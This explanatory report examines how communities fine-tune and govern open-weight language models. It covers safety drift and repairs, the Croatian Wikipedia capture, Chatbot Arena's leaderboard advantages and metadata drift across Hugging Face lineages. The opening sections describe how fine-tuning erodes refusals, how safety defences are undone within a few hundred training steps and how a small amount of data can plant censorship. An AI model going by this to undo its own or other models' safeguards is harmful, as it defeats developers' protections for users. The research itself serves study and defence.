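This involves no training and takes seconds. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning from the original model with safeguards on, which takes hours and requires the original data. Unlearning trains the finished variant against examples of harmful answers. These are the refusal rates for the best-performing method of each kind.

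| Variant | Original model | After fine-tuning | Patch | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama 8B, code | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3B, code | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

The patch is enough for mild drift but leaves severely damaged models less safe than they were originally. Several other retraining methods were barely better than no protection. The highest figures are not necessarily the best, because a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones, and this average doesn't include those refusals. Some repairs also damage other abilities. One method reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero.

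A patch that fits many variants would suit volunteers best. Han and Takahashi built one as a small, removable adapter, made once from an upstream assistant, that anyone can attach to its variants. In the Llama family, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the variants had lost, with little effect on how they handled harmless requests or on their general knowledge. In the Qwen family, safety also improved, but performance in those two areas suffered more. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, but a well-meaning community has no reason to make such attempts.

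None of these repairs includes a test of whether the variant keeps its new values. A patch pulls the weights towards a reference model with its own slant on religion and politics, so it might also undo some of the community's correction.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers would prefer safeguards that later users cannot undo. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that this can work well for whole fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI filtered the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but this appeared to have little effect. A filtered model can still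 answer dangerous questions if a user supplies a textbook.

Filtering pretraining data removes knowledge but not a model's tendency to comply, so it does not stop safety drift. Casper and colleagues note that it does not durably prevent simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a readiness to answer harmful requests. It does limit the damage when a variant drifts, because a compliant model can't provide information it never learned. Volunteers who start from a released model can't do this filtering themselves, but they can choose a model whose developer did.

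Other developers train a finished model to resist harmful retraining, but these defences have not held up well. According to Casper and colleagues, although the inventors often report that a model withstands thousands of harmful training examples, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps in independent tests. Bengio and colleagues add that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and call the technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature". Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

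Whether such a defence would also block a community's corrections depends on what it protects. A model that resists relearning how to make a nerve agent could still learn to offer religious comfort, because the two have almost nothing in common. A defence that made all the weights hard to change would stop both. So would one that protected refusals in general, since communities often want answers to questions that a developer has taught the model to avoid. Today's defences would probably not stop anyone who can run a few hundred training steps, whether they want to correct the model or misuse it. If developers had a way to make refusals permanent, it could have stopped Perplexity from removing R1's refusals about Taiwan.

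## How a small group takes control of a shared project

In almost every volunteer project, including OpenAssistant, a few people do a large share of the work. They have extra influence, but the other members can still outvote, correct or replace them. Capture occurs when a faction takes over a project's rules and official positions to serve its own ends, and the other members can no longer do any of these things.

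According to Kharazian and colleagues, scholars of government similarly separate "state capture", in which a group shapes the rules themselves, from other kinds of corruption, in which someone persuades officials to apply an existing rule in their favour. In a model project, a volunteer who slips slanted examples into the training data is breaking a rule, and other members can take the examples out. But if the volunteer's allies decide which examples count as slanted and who may remove them, the other members can do little except leave.

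### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that a small group can come to dominate an organisation without plotting to do so. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy" and thought it applied to membership organisations in general as they grow large and complex. Running the organisation becomes a job for a few professional leaders, often early members, who monopolise authority. These leaders develop interests of their own, above all in preserving the organisation, and its goals move away from what the members want.

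Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this law on 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosted public wikis written by volunteers. They used the record of every edit from 2004, when the company began, to April 2010. Their statistical models gave each wiki its own starting level and estimated what changed as its number of contributors grew. They tested three hypotheses.

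| As a wiki grows | Held constant | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes less likely to appoint new administrators | Other measured features of the wiki | Odds 0.81 times as high per log-unit increase in registered contributors |
| Its administrators do more administrative work | Total administrative activity | 3% more per 1% increase in accounts |
| Its administrators reverse more edits by experienced contributors | Total edits by experienced contributors | 5% more per 1% increase in accounts |

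A log-unit is a multiplication by about 2.7, so when a wiki grows from 100 contributors to 270, the odds that it appoints an administrator in a given week fall by about a fifth. The other two estimates apply to small changes. If they held while a wiki doubled in size, administrative work by administrators would rise about eightfold and reversals about thirtyfold. That is hard to believe, so the direction of these estimates is more reliable than their magnitude. The pattern is not limited to huge projects, since 95% of the observations come from wikis with fewer than 800 registered contributors.

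The first two results are good evidence that authority becomes concentrated, but the third is weaker evidence that leaders use that authority for their own ends. An administrator who reverses an experienced editor may be protecting the version of the page they prefer, or applying a rule that everyone agreed on. The estimates are also averages. Shaw and Hill note that some wikis looked much more democratic than others, and they leave the reasons to later research.

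The written rules of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports more than 350 open-source projects that rely largely on volunteers, suggest that hierarchy can be fairly mild. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (Chakraborti, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) analysed 328 statements from eight of the foundation's policy documents. More rules applied to ordinary participants than to people in authority, much as in a conventional company. But the rules for participants were worded no more strictly, since strong words such as "must" and weaker ones such as "may" appeared in similar proportions for both groups. That comparison covered only 63 cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The study also covers only written rules, whose effects can vary greatly depending on who enforces them.

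### How a faction took over Croatian Wikipedia

In the best-known case, a small group controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. Kharazian and colleagues compared it with Serbian Wikipedia, which faced similar threats but seems to have largely escaped capture. The two editions opened in the same month of 2003, run on the same software and serve people who can mostly understand each other's language. Since 2016, people have read each edition on about 4 million devices a month.

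The Serbian and Croatian editions of Wikipedia chose their leaders differently from early on. On Wikipedia, "bureaucrats" can add or remove administrators. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights to anyone who stayed for two. On the Croatian edition, the founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group took over. New editors could advance only through personal ties to this group, and for a time its leader was "practically the only active bureaucrat".

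A second leader of the group later set up private chat channels, where members agreed on a position before presenting it on the site as more or less unanimous. This leader also installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", volunteers who can see technical data such as the internet addresses behind accounts. Wikipedia relies on them to catch people who secretly run several accounts. One of the two eventually fabricated this kind of data to support a claim of innocence, according to a volunteer who has handled several misconduct cases. The group also used fake accounts to rig elections for administrators.

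The faction that controlled Croatian Wikipedia didn't need to abolish the site's rules, because only its members could apply them. The site had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could silence critics as they saw fit. One administrator cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another editor's work on LGBT subjects was repeatedly removed over small points of language or style. Even in June 2021, the site's page on the role of administrators gave no procedure for removing one.

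The takeover changed the articles. Jasenovac was a camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. Wikipedia's English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the victim counts of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as those of historians. Many editors gave up on the Croatian edition, which left fewer people to object.

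### Why the Serbian edition resisted

Kharazian and colleagues propose that three conditions together made capture possible. The project was worth controlling because it had a large audience that cared about national history. Its early leadership was closed to newcomers, and the project relied on personal authority instead of formal rules and institutions.

Serbian Wikipedia met only the first condition. It let newcomers become administrators and had a procedure for removing administrators who abused their rights. Voters in its elections needed an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which made it much harder to win with fake accounts. A registered non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia, promoted the encyclopedia and did outreach. Such organisations rarely interfere with articles, but they bring outside attention, which makes a takeover more likely to be noticed.

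Serbian editors also disagreed with one another about politics. One described the split between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50", and another thought this mix helped editors intervene when disputes got out of hand. A group building a model for people with similar values would lack this protection by design. For example, a religious community's project might have no members who would notice, or mind, if its leaders moved the model from offering comfort to giving political advice.

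Openness alone would not have protected the Serbian edition, because a project that makes anyone an administrator after a month is easy to infiltrate. Kharazian and colleagues stress that the edition also had rules limiting what administrators could do. In their account, closed, informal projects run the highest risk, open, formal ones run the lowest, and projects that are only open or only formal fall in between.

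This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers interviewed 15 people, five of whom worked mainly on the Croatian edition and four on the Serbian. None of the researchers speaks the language fluently, so they held the interviews in English. Machine translations of the editions' discussion pages did show similar themes. Two former administrators said to have played key roles in the capture did not reply, and most participants already saw capture as a threat. They were also explaining the outcome after they knew it. Two cases are too few to show which of the differences mattered most, and the Serbian edition also had the advantage of being larger, with 318 active editors a month against 181.

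The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reports that a Serbian Wikipedia administrator was banned from all Wikimedia projects in March 2026, and that editors then drafted an open letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers. The ban is a reason not to treat the Serbian edition as a permanent success, but it is not evidence of capture, because the newspaper lacked the capacity to investigate. Editors have also reported problems like those on Croatian Wikipedia in the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions.

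### How outsiders broke the faction's control

Editors began complaining about Croatian Wikipedia in about 2007. The Record's *wikimedia bans admin of wikipedia croatia for pushing radical right agendas* describes a Facebook page that began publicising the site's most controversial articles in 2013, and several failed attempts by Croatian editors to regain control. These attempts had little chance of success because the editors' opponents ran the site's elections and handled the complaints.

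The faction lost control only after the dispute moved to another site. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, recounts how volunteers took their evidence to Meta-Wiki, where people from all the language editions discuss shared problems. In November 2020, a discussion there ended with the faction's leading administrator banned from every edition. Other members of the group also lost their positions, and Croatian editors elected new administrators.

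The Wikimedia Foundation then commissioned an outside expert to investigate. The expert's report, published in June 2021, confirmed the bias and warned that the banned administrators might try to return under new names. It recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions and consider merging with them. A Foundation official admitted to Smallbones that the organisation had not adequately understood some of the risks. In the comments below the article, Smallbones credits the end of the capture to volunteers, who had tried for ten years with little help from the Foundation.

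Rescuing the edition required outsiders who could judge the evidence and had authority over its administrators. Even with their help, the rescue took about a decade, and the damage lasted longer. In October 2022 the edition's blocking policy was still only a proposal, and one new administrator reported that removing vandalism left little time for writing rules. Most groups that build models have no wider community that could remove their leaders, unless they join an organisation such as Apache.

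### The offices worth capturing in a model project

No faction is known to have captured a community-run model project the way one captured Croatian Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues traced 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks which open models people use and build on. Neither reports such a case, but both counted downloads and variants rather than looking for disputes over control, and Kharazian and colleagues call capture in online communities "almost entirely unstudied". Most published variants also come from individuals and have no shared positions of authority for a faction to seize. The prediction that factions will capture popular model projects remains largely untested.

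The media scholar Nathan Schneider uses the term "implicit feudalism" for the way the software behind most online communities concentrates power in a few users with special access, such as administrators and moderators. A Croatian editor interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues similarly compared administrators to medieval lords and everyone else to serfs. A group that publishes its model through an account on a hosting platform starts out in a similar position, because whoever controls the account can upload a model that doesn't follow the principles members voted for.

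A small group seeking control would most obviously want these publishing rights, because they determine which version carries the project's name. Control over the training data is less visible and possibly more useful. About 30 examples were enough to make a model censor its answers about Taiwan, and a data team could add that many without attracting attention. The team could also shape the model by leaving data out. The moderators of the American public's principles had a similar power when they decided which submissions to discard.

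Like Wikipedia's checkusers, evaluators report findings that other members have to take on trust. They choose the questions, the AI judge and the reference population, and any of these choices can make a slanted model appear balanced. A project may need to keep its test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them, but secrecy also stops members from checking the results. Having two people with different politics run the tests separately would make the results harder to fabricate.

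The last of these prizes, control of the default listing, lies partly outside the project. Most people who want a model take the version that an app or website offers first, so whoever controls that listing can decide which variant most of them use without changing any weights.

### What dissenters can take with them

Dissenters can copy an open-weight model and leave. In theory, this should restrain a project's leaders, because they could be left with no members.

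Croatian Wikipedia's critics had a similar way out in the older Serbo-Croatian edition, which covered the same subjects in a language they could read and write. One interviewee described it as a home for "refugees" from the nationalist disputes. It had only about 40 active editors a month, but it had readers on about 2 million devices, half as many as the Croatian edition. The same interviewee called it "invisible" to most Croatian internet users because search engines favour the national editions, which is probably too strong given that readership. This alternative did not stop the faction from ruling Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. It may even have helped the faction, because critics who left were no longer there to vote against it.

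People who leave a model project can take the weights, but they still need computing power to develop them. This is a minor obstacle for a small model, but for a large one the outcome of a split may depend on which side the donors of computing power support. The volunteers who lent their processors to WizardVicunaLM could have lent them to a rival instead, and a faction with a wealthy backer could outlast a majority that has none.

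Reputation and users are harder to move. A breakaway group's copy may be identical to the original, but it starts with no downloads and an unfamiliar name. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, about one in 300 of those they analysed, accounted for 49.6% of downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, the ten most popular accounts drew about 53% of downloads.

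The leading accounts do change. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads until late 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion led many amateurs to start developing models. Developers outside the top 20 then increased their share of downloads from about 20% to more than half. Concentration began rising again in 2025 as people turned to models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newcomers can evidently win users when they offer something technically new. A breakaway group that offers the same model under fairer management has much less to attract users, especially since most of them would never have heard of the dispute.

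Repackagers, who compress other people's models to run on ordinary computers, also stand between makers and users. Three of these groups, including lmstudio-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. People use them for convenience, and they haven't taken control of any project. But a breakaway variant that they don't repackage will be harder for many people to run. Compression can also weaken a correction, as it did with the smaller R1 1776, so a project's results may partly depend on outsiders' technical choices.

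### Large companies in a crowd-voted ranking

Good publicity could help an unknown variant, and one of the most influential sources of it has been Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that relies on volunteers' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The ranking gives each model a strength s, chosen so that the predicted results fit the votes as closely as possible:

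P(model i beats model j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Anyone can vote in this ranking, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies had several advantages. They examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes much of the analysis.

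The best-known finding is that companies could test many variants privately and publish only their best result. Meta tested 27 unnamed variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no university labs doing the same. The best of many scores tends to be too high even if all the models are equally good, because some will score well by luck. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of 27 equally good models will score about 20 points too high on average, and if luck moves scores by 50 points, about 100 points too high.

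The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much scores vary by chance. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage, but their paper gives two conflicting results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates that a company testing 50 variants gains about 11 points, and that even this gain disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is consistent with chance, but it shows how easily chance can move a model several places up or down the table.

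The evidence of unequal access is stronger. Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30% and 41 fully open ones about 9%. LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the sum of those last two figures. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for one from the small company Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

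Companies can use this data to train their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning data from none to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on questions taken from the site. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell slightly. An AI judge picked the winners, and human voters might have chosen differently. Still, the result suggests that volunteers' questions are valuable to the companies that collect the most of them.

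None of this is capture as defined above. No company took over the ranking's official positions, and Singh and colleagues think some of the problems came from a series of design choices and concessions to large providers. LMArena replies that any developer may test as many variants as its system can handle, and that it tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI. But a rule that applies to everyone can still mostly benefit developers with dozens of variants to enter. This is a limit of judging a project by its written rules, as the study of Apache does. After the criticism, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional until they have enough new votes.

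The organisers decide which models appear, how often and for how long, and the volunteers who vote have no say. In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). This business gives it a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks, although nobody has shown that this has affected the scores.

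A variant built to correct a value skew might do badly in a ranking like Chatbot Arena's even if nobody had an unfair advantage. Chatbot Arena's users lean towards software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A model that offers religious comfort to the bereaved would need votes from people who mostly want something else.

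### Dependence on a few upstream models

Developers of upstream models have a more basic power, because every variant inherits whatever its makers don't change. Lambert and Brand tracked how many new fine-tuned versions and adapters people published for about 1,500 prominent language models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of these new variants in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The count excludes repackaged copies and variants with five or fewer downloads, and it relies on the label that names a variant's parent. The February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released a new Qwen model that month, but the family's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that variants with safeguards removed also come mostly from a few families.

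A single decision by Alibaba about Qwen's training data can affect more variants than any faction of volunteers could reach, and the volunteers have no vote on it. They also can't easily protect themselves by switching to another Qwen variant, since all the variants may share the same skew. Alibaba's influence isn't capture either, because the company holds no office in the projects that build on Qwen.

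They can switch to another family, and many people have. Meta's Llama models accounted for 44% of new variants in August 2024 and 11% by February 2026. The share built on European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, fell from 58% to 4% in about two years. A developer's lead can therefore disappear much faster than the Croatian administrators' did. But a project that switches has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests on the new model, and if it stays with the old one, its variant will gradually fall behind.

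## How norms drift in communities and in model lineages

Norm drift is gradual change in what a community accepts or practises. It can take a volunteer project far from its original norms without any faction taking control. Members can still outvote or replace the people in charge, which they can't do in a captured project, but they don't because each change seems too small to fight over or because the people who would have objected have already left.

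Suppose a group builds a model that offers religious comfort to grieving users who want it. Early on, the volunteers agree to leave out training examples that mention hell. Later reviewers read this as a ban on all doctrine, and the members who valued doctrine lose interest and stop contributing. After two years, the model offers a vague spirituality that no believer asked for and nobody voted for. Fair elections and limits on administrators, which helped protect Serbian Wikipedia from capture, would not have prevented this change.

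### How early rules harden

The first people in a project usually write its rules. *Templates and sovereignty* argues that a relatively small group of users created many of the most important rules in five language editions of Wikipedia, while claiming to speak for the whole community.

Rules like these become harder to change as a project ages. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, traced this on the English Wikipedia. In 2005 the site set up a formal procedure for proposing rules, and editors accepted 27 of that year's 217 proposals (12%). In 2006 they accepted 24 of 348 (7%). The acceptance rate then stayed at about 7.5%, while the number of proposals fell to 16 in 2011.

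Changes to existing rules met more resistance too. Halfaker and colleagues analysed about 120,000 edits to pages of rules and advice. The odds that another editor would reverse such an edit rose by about 13% each year, but were about 25% lower for each year its author had been a member. People with new ideas increasingly wrote "essays" instead, pages of advice that nobody has to follow. Editors wrote 69 essays in 2005 and at least 185 a year from 2007.

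Stable rules can protect a community's original aims only if later members interpret them as the founders did. How the community treats newcomers affects who those later members are.

### How newcomers are turned away

The number of people making at least five edits a month on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007. To test whether the later decline was due to newer recruits being less serious, Halfaker and colleagues had experienced editors judge the first contributions of 100 newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the dates. The share judged to be at least trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, but then held fairly steady.

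The site's treatment of these well-meaning newcomers changed more. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share who had an edit reversed in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Rejection probably drove some newcomers away, as Halfaker and colleagues conclude, but their own estimates suggest that it explains little of this drop. Having an edit reversed lowered a well-meaning newcomer's odds of staying by about 40%, which would turn a 26% chance into roughly 17%. Because the share whose edits were reversed rose by only 12 percentage points, overall retention should have fallen by about one point, not fourteen. Reversals made with software tools did more damage, but even if all the extra reversals had been made that way, retention would have fallen by about three points. Most of the decline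 must have had other causes, such as the deletion of newcomers' articles or the growing complexity of the rules.

The tools also made rejection less personal. In 2010, when newcomers tried to discuss a reversal, editors who had made it by hand replied 56% of the time. Editors who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time. A model project that screens contributed examples with an AI judge could easily leave its newcomers' questions unanswered too.

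Wikipedia is unusual, so TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated most of the analysis on more than 700 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia. The average wiki grew for three or four years and then shrank. Newcomers who had an edit reversed had about half the odds of staying that other newcomers had, almost exactly as on Wikipedia. Edits to policy pages also became more likely to be reversed as a wiki aged, as they had on Wikipedia. The wikis started in different years, so a single outside event, such as the rise of Facebook, can't account for the pattern.

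The replication supports the description better than the explanation. On the average Wikia wiki, rejections rose in the first year, levelled off, and rose again only in the fourth year, around the time the number of editors started falling. Rejection may therefore be partly a symptom of decline. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also could not judge whether the newcomers meant well, and their wikis used too few bots to test the effect of automated tools. *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), the Community Data Science Collective's summary of the work, says that no research they know of, including their own, satisfactorily explains why communities rise and decline. According to the University of Washington (2025), Hill later found a similar pattern on sites about subjects as different as rock climbing and open-source software, with new content rising steeply and then gradually falling after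 five to seven years.

For a model project, who stays matters more than why others leave. If few newcomers stay and long-standing members decide how to interpret the rules, the model will increasingly reflect the people who were comfortable in the project from the start.

### How Wikipedia's idea of neutrality changed

The meaning of a rule can change while its wording stays the same. Wikipedia requires a "neutral point of view", which means representing all the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. A political scientist traced how the English edition applied this rule between 2001 and 2020 by rating the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. The five-step scale ran from treating a fringe claim as normal to stating flatly that it was wrong.

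The articles moved towards the second end over the years, and none moved the other way. The early article on homeopathy presented advocates' claims alongside critics' claims. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine".

Wikipedia's neutrality rule was vague enough to support two interpretations. One camp of editors thought neutrality meant reporting each side and letting readers decide. The other thought it meant following the best sources and calling false claims false. Elected arbitrators, who handle the site's worst disputes, ruled on climate change in 2005 and on pseudoscience in 2006. They mainly punished members of the first camp, officially for their conduct. A small set of experienced editors, many from the second camp, then wrote guidelines on reliable sources and fringe theories, which helped that camp win later arguments.

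As the first camp kept losing, some of its members adapted, some broke the rules and were banned, and many left. Changes on Wikipedia need broad agreement, so a large enough minority can block them. For years, editors who wanted to ban unreliable newspapers had failed to get that agreement. In 2017, with fewer opponents remaining, the community voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for facts. It did the same to 38 other sources over the next four years.

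This was drift rather than capture, because editors argued on public pages and elected the people who enforced the result. But Croatian Wikipedia started with the same core rules and moved towards pseudohistory, so the wording of a rule does little to determine which way a community drifts.

English Wikipedia's drift made it a better encyclopedia, at least for readers who want articles to agree with the scientific evidence. The drift also departed from the founders' intentions, and Larry Sanger, the co-founder who wrote the neutrality rule, has condemned it. A project that treated every departure from its founding aims as a fault would have to count this improvement as a fault too.

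Drift is harder to call an improvement when the dispute is about values rather than facts. Evidence can show that homeopathy doesn't work, but it can't settle whether a chatbot should mention God to a widow. If the religious members of a project lose a few early votes and leave, the remaining members will agree more and the model may become more consistent, but neither change would mean that the model serves grieving people better.

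The evidence that departures caused the change is fairly strong. In a sample of contested votes from across the site, editors on the losing side were more likely to have left since. The change also began about a decade before 2016, so neither Donald Trump's election nor the alarm about fake news started it. Changing public attitudes are harder to rule out, although many of the editors on both sides kept voting the same way for years. The study covers one site in depth, so it shows that departures can change a project's direction but not how often they do.

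### How rules change on Reddit and Mastodon

On Reddit, departures seem to matter much less. In *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, Smith and Hill (2026) followed 316 subreddits (Reddit forums) that had gone through a public conflict involving their moderators. They divided September 2020 to May 2022 into periods averaging 37 days. Written rules changed in 10% of the periods and the team of moderators in 31%. Changes were more common when members complained more about the moderators. Changes had little or no connection with how many active members stopped posting, though this result varied with the definition of "active".

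The two sites' procedures could explain the difference. Wikipedia's editors decide questions together, so when those on the losing side leave, the balance of opinion among the remaining editors shifts. On Reddit, the moderators write the rules and stay in charge no matter who leaves. A model project that lets members vote on its principles would be open to the same kind of drift as Wikipedia. A project whose founder decides everything would be steadier, as long as the founder's own views didn't change.

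Smith and Hill's result is a correlation, so some complaints may have followed a change instead of prompting it. They also counted rule changes without recording the direction of each change. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied direction using archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. They describe a ratchet in which communities readily add rules but rarely cut them back. New subreddits also increasingly start with a ready-made set of rules instead of writing their own. Growing communities adopted more rules whether or not similar communities were doing so. Rules also spread through moderators who served in several subreddits, but Van Koevering and colleagues found no sign that other subreddits were copying the most prestigious ones.

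Some kinds of rule were less settled than others. The researchers measured volatility as

volatility = changes in the number of rules of one kind ÷ all the rules of that kind, added up over every snapshot

Rules about enforcement scored 1.08, while rules about civility and staying on topic both scored 0.70. Moderators apparently revised their rules on enforcement more often than their rules on what to forbid.

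The ranking is more believable than the scores. The archive holds fewer than five snapshots per subreddit on average, so many months of edits can look like one large change. The AI model that categorized the rules agreed with the majority of human coders on only 67% of them. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) checked rules every week or two for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 1% of them per week, and that many of those edits only fixed punctuation or capitalization.

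Rules may accumulate partly because adding one brings moderators quick approval. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) examined 67,545 rules in 5,225 communities and found that members viewed their moderators' governance more favourably right after a new rule appeared. The effect wore off in about six months, and moderators might then want to add another rule.

Larger communities also have longer rulebooks on Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers. *Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) compared 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers. A server with ten times as many users as another had, on average, 34% more rules and 53% more words in them. Its rules also scored about eight points lower on a 100-point readability scale. Because the study compared different servers at one point in time, it doesn't prove that a server adds rules as it grows.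 The researchers could recover older versions of the rules for 60 servers. Only 19% of these had changed noticeably between 2022 and 2023, and 10% in the following year.

If model projects follow the same pattern, the successful ones will have the longest and least readable rules. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that hard-to-read rules give moderators more power to interpret them. Wikipedia's experience with neutrality shows how much interpretation alone can change a project.

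### Family trees of models

Individuals make most published variants, so any drift from one generation of models to the next would have to come from many separate decisions that happen to shift the models in the same direction.

Laufer and colleagues looked for this kind of drift in 1.86 million model entries on Hugging Face. Makers can tag a model with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. The trees leave out any relationship that a maker didn't record.

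To measure how much two models resemble each other, Laufer and colleagues compared their metadata, the short structured labels that give a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, one for each term. The number is how often the term appears, divided by the share of all models that have it, so a rare label counts for more than a common one. For two models with lists a and b,

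similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' size. Two identical lists score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. In this made-up example, different people have made two variants of a developer's model.

| Label | Number if present | Parent | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
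| Text generation | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| English | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hindi | 6 | yes | no | no |
| Developer's own licence | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Apache licence | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Name of a training tool | 4 | no | yes | no |
| Name of a dataset | 4 | no | no | yes |

The two variants have a similarity score of 0.52 with each other, but each scores only 0.17 with the parent. In the real data, Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

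If makers changed labels at random, each variant would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two, so siblings would be closer to their parent than to each other. For siblings to be closer to each other, their makers must be independently making many of the same changes.

These makers may use the same software without sharing any aims. About 30% of the variants' model cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and training programs that fill in the cards will make their users' models look alike. Very popular parents also dominate the calculation, because a model with 500 fine-tuned variants supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings, while one with five supplies ten.

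### Looser licences, thinner documentation, more English

Licences tend to become looser from parent model to child model. The licence changed in about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child links. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes ran in the same direction along it. If the changes had been random, about half would have. The licences of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which restrict how people may use the models, came near the start of the order, and permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 mostly came later.

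Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a variant to include Google's terms, which rule out uses such as sexual chatbots. Variants that replace this licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such limits. Some of these relabelled variants may break the original licence, though that matters only if someone enforces it. People who build on them may never learn that the restrictions existed.

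Model cards also tend to get shorter down a lineage. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. This makes unintended drift more likely, because later developers may not know the purpose of the behavior they are changing. If the first maker explains that a model should offer religious comfort only to users who mention their faith, and the second maker's card leaves that out, a third may train the restraint away without noticing.

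In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found almost no connection between a model's downloads and how much safety and governance information its card contained, and only 21% of the models had an acceptable-use policy. They also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Many models are trained on other models' text or judgements, and their makers rarely disclose this in any standard way. A variant can therefore pick up its framing of a subject from a model that isn't in its recorded lineage.

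The third change, a shift towards English, is the most directly relevant to value skew. Upstream models often list many languages, while their fine-tuned variants tend to list one or a few, most often English. More than 75% of all models that list any language include English. Chinese is second at 4.4%, and Laufer and colleagues saw no comparable shift towards it, despite the growing number of Chinese developers.

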